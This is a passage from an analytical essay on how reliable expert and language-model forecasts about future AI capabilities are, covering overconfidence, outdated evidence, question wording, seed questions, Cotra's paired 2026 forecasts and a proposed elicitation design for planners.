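| Double the odds every six months | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 42% |

Someone using the first method would feel very safe claiming that AI won't score 25% within two years, while someone using the second would expect it to pass 25% within 18 months.

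Extrapolating from a curve can also produce forecasts that are too high. Some of AI Digest's respondents argued that scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the software benchmark, were on the steep part of their curve and would reach about 90%, but they stopped at 80.9%.

These mistakes look fairly easy to fix. An organiser can plot past scores on an odds scale, and ask experts what happens under each trend before asking how likely each trend is. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved, although this is his own assessment and covers less than a year. Of the five formal forecasts he made in August 2025, three fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

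### Old systems and underclaiming

A forecast can already be out of date when someone makes it. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of the entrants AI would beat in a programming contest, and some people's highest estimate was below half. Carlini (2025) thinks o1 could probably have beaten half the entrants in some contest at the time, so these estimates would have been too low already. He has some sympathy for these people, because anyone who last tried AI in early 2023 would have rightly thought it bad at programming.

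Even a careful survey can give respondents old information. AI Digest told its respondents that the AI companies' combined annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, but part of that figure dated from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the old number explains perhaps two fifths of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion.

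Researchers also help keep old failures in circulation. In *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, Bowman (2021) warned that language technology researchers were playing down the technology's successes to avoid adding to the hype, and that this often led them to make false claims about its limits. He called this "underclaiming" in the published version, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022).

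One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled AI systems but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 on the original test to 39 on the harder altered version. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version. Yet Bowman found an award-winning 2020 paper that cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

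Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models, all from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, AI's time horizon grows about 35-fold in three years.

Newer models would often have given very different results. On one set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later model DeBERTa scored 96%. A forecaster who relied on papers about BERT could have predicted that AI would fail this test after DeBERTa had already passed it.

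Bowman describes a similar problem with arguments about what is possible in principle. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this argument under some definitions of "meaning", but points out that it gives no basis for predicting how well a model will do text-only tasks such as translation. Other researchers cited the argument as if it showed that models performed badly.

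He suspects that some researchers stress the limits of AI to discourage harmful uses. He thinks this can easily backfire, because a company that sees a system working well will stop listening to people who said otherwise, even when they warn about real harms such as bias. Some underclaiming probably happens because a paper that presents a new method needs a problem for the method to solve, and an old failure provides one.

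Old information should be the easiest cause to remove, since organisers can give experts the latest results and an hour with the best available model. But organisers can't give them access to unreleased models, and current knowledge isn't enough anyway. According to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, Tao tested one of the company's models on difficult problems in September 2024. He said that working with it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Two months later, he still expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to remain beyond AI for years. By March 2026, he considered AI models "ready for primetime" in mathematics.

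### Too much certainty

Over 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates about politics and economics from 284 experts (*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, 2019). About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. About 27% of the events they called sure things did not happen, according to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*.

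How bad the 15% figure is depends on what "nearly impossible" meant. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the study, says that experts rated each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. If ratings of 1 counted as nearly impossible, the experts were allowing up to a 10% chance, and 15% is only a little worse than they claimed. If only ratings of 0 counted, they were badly overconfident, since anyone who believed the chance was above 5% should have rounded up to 1. *Long range subjective probability*, which uses the same data, says that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly Tetlock's experts did.

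Moore and colleagues studied forecasters who worked under much better conditions, in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 people answered 344 questions about world events and received regular scores. They were 65.4% sure of their answers on average and were right 63.3% of the time. Those who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. An hour of training and working in an online team together cut this to 0.7 points.

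That excellent result does not extend to the most confident forecasts. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty were right only 84% of the time. The drop near 100% appeared in every group, including the trained teams. It was largest for extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened, which is when a planner would want an impossibility claim.

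The agency had left out questions it considered too easy, so certainty was rarely justified in this tournament. People who are certain about obvious impossibilities, such as AI moving the Moon, will be right more than 84% of the time. But when forecasters state 99% confidence in the sort of claim a planner might need, they may be right no more than 85% or 90% of the time.

Carlini's survey revealed overconfidence before anyone knew the outcomes. He asked for ranges that respondents were 90% sure would contain the answer, and they could give a range as wide as "0 to 100%". But their ranges for the programming contest were so narrow and scattered that at least half will miss the result, whatever it is.

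Carlini saw the same overconfidence in the answers to all his questions, both from people who expected AGI soon and from people who thought language models would never be useful. His respondents were readers of his website, not a panel of experts, but most of the specialists who have answered Cooke's seed questions were also overconfident.

Training and practice evidently help with ordinary uncertainty. For extreme claims, an organiser could cap confidence at about 90% for anyone without a long record of scored forecasts. Choosing people who change their minds may also help. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many. After a surprise, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

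### The wording of the question

In the 2023 survey, asking AI researchers about occupations instead of tasks moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. The 10% dates matter more for impossibility claims, and Grace and colleagues report that these were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The researchers were therefore 90% confident that the limit would hold until 2027 or 2037, depending on which word the question used.

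Grace and colleagues do not know why the 50% dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it wasn't chance. Some respondents may have been thinking of when employers would adopt AI, although the question told them not to. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people also had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

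The largest group of jobs the experts named, with 91 answers, fell under "Computer and Mathematical". AI has since made some of its fastest progress in that kind of work.

Experts' answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a fixed year than when they were asked for the year at a fixed probability. One possible reason is that listing 10, 20 and 50 years makes a long wait seem normal, while asking when the chance reaches 10% makes people think about how the machine might arrive early. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

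Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the form included example odds for rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Still, the form could easily account for the difference between a claim made with 99% confidence and one made with 99.9%.

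Researchers would remove some of the inconsistency if they asked each expert the same question in several ways, showed her where her answers conflict and let her reconcile them. They still wouldn't learn from this which of her original answers was closer to the truth. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a thorough effort to improve the survey, in which test respondents thought aloud as they answered, but still advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

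### Who chooses the tasks

Survey organisers choose tasks that AI might plausibly do soon and leave out those it clearly won't. This selection can make good forecasters look bad.

Suppose an expert makes 1,000 impossibility claims at 95% confidence. For 900 of the tasks, the chance that AI succeeds is 1%, and for the other 100 it is 41%. About 50 claims fail, or 5%, so the expert is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose an organiser with a good sense of where AI is heading asks only about the 100 tasks with a 41% chance and 100 of the others. About 42 of those 200 claims fail, or 21%.

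Organisers do select questions. The agency behind Moore and colleagues' tournament rejected events that it thought had a less than 10% or more than 90% chance of happening. AI Digest chose about half its questions to track progress towards AI that automates AI research. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath when leading models were already scoring above 90% on older mathematics tests, so it had good reason to look for problems slightly too hard for them.

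Choosing a task can also make AI more likely to succeed at it. Epoch AI mentions that some people at AI companies have the job of raising scores on SWE-Bench Verified. A company has much less reason to work on a task that nobody measures.

Another kind of selection makes AI look worse than it is. Bowman describes tests built entirely from questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly. He points out that someone could build the same kind of test for a careful person. Forecasters who start from these scores will expect too little from AI.

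Organisers could reduce selection by drawing tasks at random from a catalogue of human work. That would test the experts more fairly, but it would tell planners little, because they need the failure rate on the kinds of questions they select. A regulator, for example, asks about cyberattacks because AI may soon be able to carry them out.

### Were the forecasters just unlucky?

Perhaps the forecasters were reasonable and AI progressed unusually fast for a couple of years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on unsolved problems reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems meant for top human experts. One burst of progress like this could refute dozens of forecasts at once, so the number of misses is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks.

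Some misses seem forgivable. AI Digest's respondents expected unusually fast progress but still forecast far too little revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. As Todd says of his own forecasts, nobody could be sure in early 2025 that the faster trend would last. Most of AI Digest's median forecasts for benchmarks were close, which suggests that people are capable of reasoning about AI progress.

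But forecasters should allow for fast periods. Suppose someone in 2022 saw a 10% chance of a burst of very fast progress, and an even chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 if the burst happened. The chance of gold would then be at least 5%, more than twice the superforecasters' 2.3%. With the same even chance of gold, their figure requires the chance of a burst to be below 5%, which seems too low for a young technology that had already surprised people several times.

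Much of the other evidence has nothing to do with how fast AI improved. Carlini's ranges would have missed even if progress had been slow. Researchers gave inconsistent dates for tasks and occupations in three surveys, and Bowman complained about underclaiming before ChatGPT existed. In Moore and colleagues' tournament, forecasts made with certainty failed 16% of the time, and these were about subjects such as elections and nuclear tests.

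The pattern is decades old. The mathematician Richard Borcherds, another of Epoch AI's interviewees, remembers strong chess players telling him 20 or 30 years earlier that computers would soon stop improving because they would never understand some things about chess. He therefore gives little weight to mathematicians who now make the same argument. The anecdote covers only players who turned out to be wrong, and Borcherds may have forgotten others who expected to lose to computers.

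Fast progress probably explains much of why the experts' median dates were so late. It is a much weaker explanation for the failure of claims they made with 96% or 98% confidence. A slow year would help test how much fast progress explains. If AI progress stalled in 2027 and one in seven of the experts' 95% claims about that year still failed, those failures would need another explanation.

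## Whether seed questions can make the bounds reliable

Overconfidence is a habit, so an organiser may be able to detect it before anyone relies on the expert. Cooke's seed questions are designed to do this. The OECD and SaferAI did not use them in their AI panels, so there is only indirect evidence that experts who do well on seed questions will make good impossibility claims about AI.

### What ten seeds can reveal

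AI suits the method better than most subjects because new results come out all the time. An organiser who wants claims about December can ask in January for 95% upper bounds on ten benchmark scores due by April, then leave out the experts who do badly. Questions about revenue or public opinion, like those in AI Digest's survey, would also work as seeds if their deadlines were nearer.

An expert whose bounds are far too low is easy to spot with ten seed questions. If the 95% bounds are calibrated and the questions are independent, AI will exceed three or more of the ten bounds only about 1% of the time. If each bound fails half the time, that happens about 95% of the time.

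Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. In Tetlock's study and in the intelligence agency's tournament, about 15% of the most confident forecasts failed. An expert whose 95% bounds fail that often has only an 18% chance of missing three or more of ten seed questions. So ten seeds should remove someone who has barely followed AI since 2023, but will let through most people who say 95% when they should say 85%.

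### Why a good record may not carry over

A benchmark result published in April usually comes from a model that was already well into development in January, whereas a claim about December can turn out to be false because of a method no company has used yet.

In late 2024 the new method was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Someone who had extended that score's trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated later progress, and all the models that then set new records were reasoning models. But on FrontierMath o3 made its sudden jump that December, so an expert could have done well on seed questions in the summer of 2024 and then been badly wrong about mathematics.

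The direction of an expert's errors can change. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports that she overestimated AI's 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark in AI Digest's survey. An organiser who corrected her next forecasts for this would have shifted them towards slower progress. But by August 2026, she thought AI was reaching her milestones for that year 30–50% faster than she had predicted. This is one person over two years, and most of the 2026 milestones weren't benchmark scores, but it shows how a sensible correction can make a bound worse.

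Skill may not carry over between subjects either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions and have done worse on politics and culture. *AI 2027*, for example, was roughly right about technical progress but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. An organiser who wants claims about what governments or employers will do with AI therefore needs seed questions about governments and employers.

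The 2022 tournament offers some evidence that short-run accuracy does not show whom to trust about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on existential risk by 2100. The most and least accurate forecasters held similar views about the risk, so a planner could not use their records to choose between optimists and pessimists.

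This result is discouraging, but it doesn't test seed questions. Nobody knows yet which views about 2100 are right, so the institute could compare forecasters' accuracy only with their opinions. The accurate forecasters may still turn out to have been better at predicting 2100. Also, only a few of the resolved questions concerned AI, and others covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A seed question about benchmark scores in April is much more closely related to a claim about scores in December than hydrogen prices are to human extinction.

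Errors that all the experts share are a more serious problem. When organisers average probability distributions, the combined 95% bound can't be higher than the highest bound any expert gave. In the earlier example with one good expert and nine overconfident ones, weighting worked because there was a good expert to give more weight to. If all ten experts give bounds of 60 or lower, no set of weights will produce a bound of 70.

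Disease forecasters have run into the same limit. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States from dozens of models. Combining the forecasts brought a 34% improvement, whereas combining forecasts from unbiased models with independent errors would have brought a 97% improvement. Most of the models were wrong at the same time and in the same direction.

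### How many claims it takes

Suppose a panel wants to show that its "impossible" claims fail less than 5% of the time. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance that *n* independent claims would all hold is 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 claims without a failure are enough to show it with 95% confidence. The number rises if the panel has a failure:

| Failure rate to rule out | Claims needed with no failures | Claims needed with one failure |
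|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A panel that makes ten claims each quarter would need 18 months to reach 59 and seven and a half years to reach 299, by which time both the AI systems and the experts may be very different. Good panels would also often fail the test. A panel with a long-run failure rate of only 1% has a 55% chance of making 59 claims without a failure.

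Asking more experts doesn't shorten the wait. If twenty experts make the same ten claims, there are 200 forecasts but still only ten outcomes to score them against.

The bigger problem is that the claims aren't independent. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, each claim has a 1% chance of failing, and in the tenth a breakthrough raises this to 41%. The long-run failure rate is 5%. If the panel makes all 59 claims in a single year, the chance that they all hold is 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁹, or about 50%, compared with 5% if the claims were independent. A perfect score in one year is therefore very weak evidence that the long-run failure rate is below 5%. To show with 95% confidence that such breakthroughs come in fewer than one year in ten, the panel would need 29 years without one.

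Mathematics had a breakthrough of this kind in 2026. Cotra noted in August that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months. A sceptic who had separately claimed that AI would not settle each one would have been wrong a dozen times, largely for the same reason.

Seeds have the same weakness. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* re-examined three panels, on political violence, terrorism and oil, whose seeds often measured the same thing in several regions or years. In its main estimates, 18 to 21 seeds held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more seeds can't provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

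Related seed questions can also give good experts bad scores. If one surprising model raises ten benchmark scores in the same month, an expert with reasonable ranges will miss many of them at once. In the paper's simulations, Cooke's usual formula rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a cut-off meant to reject 5%. Nobody can tell from the experts' answers alone whether a panel shares a bias or met one unlucky surprise. Historical data on how the correct answers to seed questions move together would help, but only a few years of it exist for AI.

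This also weakens the evidence that performance weights beat equal weights on held-back seeds. If researchers divide related seeds at random, the same surprise affects both halves, and the experts who happened to be right about it score well on both. It would be fairer to keep related seeds in the same half. For AI, this might mean setting the weights using results from before a major model release and testing them on results from after it.

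### Cotra's paired forecasts

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a good model for an individual expert. In January she chose five fields and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Each of the harder tasks amounts to an impossibility claim at 80% confidence. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she scored all ten as of 13 August:

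| Field | Task at about 80% | August | Task at about 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
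| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as named favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The pairs show roughly where the limit lies. Knowing that AI can probably handle a birthday party but probably not a wedding is more useful than either forecast alone. Cotra also set an exact deadline, 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. In doubtful cases, she lets the AI spend about what a person would charge for the same job. Because she chose five very different fields, a single breakthrough was unlikely to refute all her forecasts. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while progress in logistics and video roughly matched them.

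The unclear cases show what the wording left out. For the birthday party, every component seemed to be available, but Cotra couldn't find anyone who had put them together. She asked two AI models. Fable thought someone probably had, without publicising it. Sol thought probably not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She also suspected that an AI could do it if somebody spent more effort and money than a child's party would justify. Her January rules left such cases to the judgement of friends who know AI well, but a trial with one real party would have been better evidence.

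Several visual novels on sale were advertised as made almost entirely by AI. Cotra suspected that people had given the AI more guidance on most of them than the single paragraph her task allows, but she thought a good AI agent could probably do the task within that limit.

The mathematics paper matters most because it determines whether one of her five impossibility claims failed. She first declared the claim beaten, but several people replied that an AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. She concluded that the forecast had been "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The Navier–Stokes solution a month later makes the mathematics hard to dispute, but leaves open whether an AI can write it up. Her average Brier score on the harder tasks is 0.16 if this claim failed and the other four hold, and 0.04 if all five hold, so the interpretation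 of "write" changes her score by a factor of four.

One failure in five is what Cotra expected, but five claims are a tiny sample. Assuming the tasks were independent, exactly one would happen 41% of the time if each had the 20% chance she gave it, and 26% of the time if each had a 40% chance.

Her method has other weaknesses. She graded herself, though openly and against her own interest. The *Slay the Spire 2* task changed between the two posts, from matching "a top player" to matching one who has played for 50 hours. The change made no difference, since the agents she found had won six of ten games at the basic difficulty and none of the 21 games two levels up, but a resolver should work from fixed wording. She also thinks that she set the two video tasks too close together, and that choosing tasks because they were easy to specify favoured AI.

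Planners will usually want more than 80% confidence, and Cotra was more confident than that that a few extreme outcomes would not happen. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. A track record would need 598 independent claims without a failure to support a figure as low as 0.5%.

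### An elicitation for one capability

Suppose a company that organises events wants to know in January 2027 which of its jobs AI won't be able to do by the end of the year. It could extend Cotra's party and wedding into a ladder of tasks and ask a panel for a probability on each. The numbers here are invented:

| Rung | Event an AI organises from start to finish | Panel's chance by 31 December 2027 |
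|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restaurant dinner for 8 | 97% |
| 2 | Child's birthday party for 20 | 88% |
| 3 | Staff meeting for 50 in another city | 60% |
| 4 | Wedding for 100 | 22% |
| 5 | Three-day conference for 500 | 4% |
| 6 | Music festival for 5,000 | 1% |

The organisers write the rules before anyone gives a number. The AI gets a one-page brief and money for the event, and running the AI may cost no more than a human planner's fee. The AI may book caterers and venues like any other customer.

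Each expert then imagines that it is January 2028 and an AI has organised the conference, and writes a page on how it happened. One expert might write that the AI rang a professional conference organiser and paid her to do everything. The rules don't forbid that yet, and it is better to discover the gap in January than in December. Another might write that hotels had started taking bookings directly from AI agents, so the AI no longer had to haggle by phone. Someone who thinks only about how clever the models are could easily miss that route.

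The experts then give their probabilities privately, discuss them and answer again, as in IDEA. The ladder helps reveal careless answers. An expert can't sensibly give the wedding a higher chance than the staff meeting, and one who drops from 90% to 1% between neighbouring rungs should be able to explain why the next event is so much harder.

The organisers might ask experts for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on 20 seed questions with numerical answers. Half the answers could be scores due by April on tests of computer use, and half could be results from unpublished trials of AI event planning. For each seed, the organisers record the subject, the date and which company's model produced the result, so that they can later check how many of the 20 results were correlated. They leave out experts who clearly fail on the seeds and give the others equal weight, since 20 related seeds are too few to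 rank competent people.

A resolver with no stake in the answer also runs a trial in December. The best available systems get three real briefs for each disputed rung, and a human planner watches every booking. If she has to step in, the AI has failed. The trial costs money and requires couples who will accept some risk to their wedding, but it avoids the argument over whether anyone has already done it without publicizing it.

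The conference is the easiest event to which the panel gives less than a 5% chance, so the 95% bound would be "no conference for 500". The organisers then add a margin based on past misses. Suppose the panel has published 19 earlier bounds on similar ladders. Fifteen held, and in the other four cases AI achieved the event that the panel had ruled out but not the next one up. The largest miss was one rung, so the organisers move the new bound up one rung and publish "no festival for 5,000".

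If a new case is like the 19 before it, a bound widened by the largest earlier miss has at most a one in 20 chance of failing. Statisticians call this correction conformal prediction. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recommends it for ranges produced by language models, with at least 15 past cases for each model and subject. Fifteen cases support about 94% confidence, while the five benchmark forecasts in AI Digest's survey would support only 83%. A new panel has no past misses, so it should use a similar panel's misses or claim less confidence.

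The margin needs 19 past cases rather than 59 because its guarantee is weaker. It is right 95% of the time on average across panels, but a panel whose 19 past cases all came from easy years may end up with too small a margin. If progress breaks sharply from its past pattern, the new case will be unlike the old ones and the one-in-20 error rate will no longer apply.

Several parts of this design have never been tried on AI:

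| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ladder of tasks | SaferAI has used one for cyber risk. Its effect on accuracy is untested |
| Private answers, discussion, private answers again | Tested in other fields |
| Written account of how AI might succeed | Proposal |
| Seed questions | Tested in other fields, mostly on quantities. Untested for impossibility claims about AI |
| Leaving out the worst experts and weighting the rest equally | Proposal, based on what seeds seem to do best |
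| Independent resolver | Standard practice on forecasting sites |
| Paid trial at the deadline | Proposal |
| Margin from past misses | Recommended for language models. A proposal for expert panels |

The seeds and the margin are the steps most worth testing. An organiser could test the seeds by running two panels on the same ladder, one with seeds and one without, and comparing the results. One ladder would show very little, so the comparison would need many capabilities and more than one year.

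### Language models as panellists

A panel of language models costs very little and can answer again whenever a new model comes out. The models have also become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its general forecasting test. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation.

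*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels on something closer to AI capabilities. Each panel had five simulated experts, all played by one language model. They were given AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked to estimate a score that had been left out. With the two leading models tested, the estimates were off by only about five or six percentage points on average. But the experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the missing agent had beaten every agent on the list, which is the kind of extrapolation that an upper bound on next year's AI always requires.

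Forecasts of scientific progress show a similar weakness. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about advances made after their training data ended. None got more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six also expected advances to come later than they did, with the median delay ranging from four months to more than two years across models. Given the same background material on AI advances, people got 73% right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. The people answered after many of the events had happened, so memory may have helped them, although they were told to skip any events they recognised. The models are also well behind today's best.

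*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five more recent models could predict how much each of 269 ideas would change the score of a machine-learning system. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results. When an idea made a large difference, it typically predicted about 60% of the change. This shortfall need not be a bias, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who could explain half of the variation would predict only about half of a large change, since it can't tell in advance which ideas will have large effects. Bounds should therefore come from asking a model for a range instead of a best guess.

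Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Giving each copy a different persona, as SaferAI did, may add less variety than it appears to.

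Using different companies' models doesn't solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent models. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since any two forecasters who say 30% will both be 70 points too low if the event happens. But the models also scored much worse than human forecasters on the same questions, so they shared errors that people avoided. Using better models may increase the correlation, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies.

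Seed questions can still help when a panel mixes good and bad models, though choosing one good model may work just as well. On the harder of the two benchmarks in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, the best single model was slightly more accurate than a weighted panel of seven.

It seems sensible to count all the language models together as one panellist, give them the same seed questions as everyone else, and use them mainly to suggest routes to a task that the experts missed and to look for loopholes in the rules. Lorenz and Fritz traced one large disagreement between their simulated panel and a human one to an ambiguous question, and the gap closed after they reworded it. Finding such an ambiguity during a human Delphi study, which typically takes three or four months, could mean starting again.

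### What a planner could do with the result

How much confidence a planner needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent $50 million of damage if AI gained some ability that year. Dropping the safeguard makes sense only if the chance of AI gaining the ability is below 2%, so a 95% bound is not good enough. For its record to support a 98% bound, a panel would need 149 independent claims without a failure. The events company has an easier decision, because if it keeps its conference staff based on a 90% bound and turns out to be wrong, it has only wasted some salaries.

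Some official probability thresholds are far too low for any panel to support. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that the United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks judged less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Confirming a claim at that level would take about 300,000 successes in a row.

Regulators already ask for these estimates without saying how to make them. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act requires "state of the art" methods for estimating the largest risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define those methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. A regulator could ask companies to publish a ladder with probabilities and fixed rules. The first year's probabilities might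 be poor, but the regulator could score them, which it can't do with a paragraph that calls a risk "low".

The ladder can also help someone who doesn't trust the probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe if-then commitments, which fix in advance what an organisation will do once AI reaches a given ability, whenever that happens. The events company could commit to retraining its wedding planners as soon as an AI passes the trial for a 50-person meeting. A regulator could start building a safeguard when AI is two rungs below the dangerous task, if AI normally takes longer to climb two rungs than the safeguard takes to build. This fails if one new model clears both rungs at once, so work on a safeguard that takes years to build shouldn't wait until AI is two rungs away.

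A ladder also gives no information about tasks that nobody thought to put on it. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country prepared for one. Mengesha and colleagues write that in these preparations the country had not anticipated spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.
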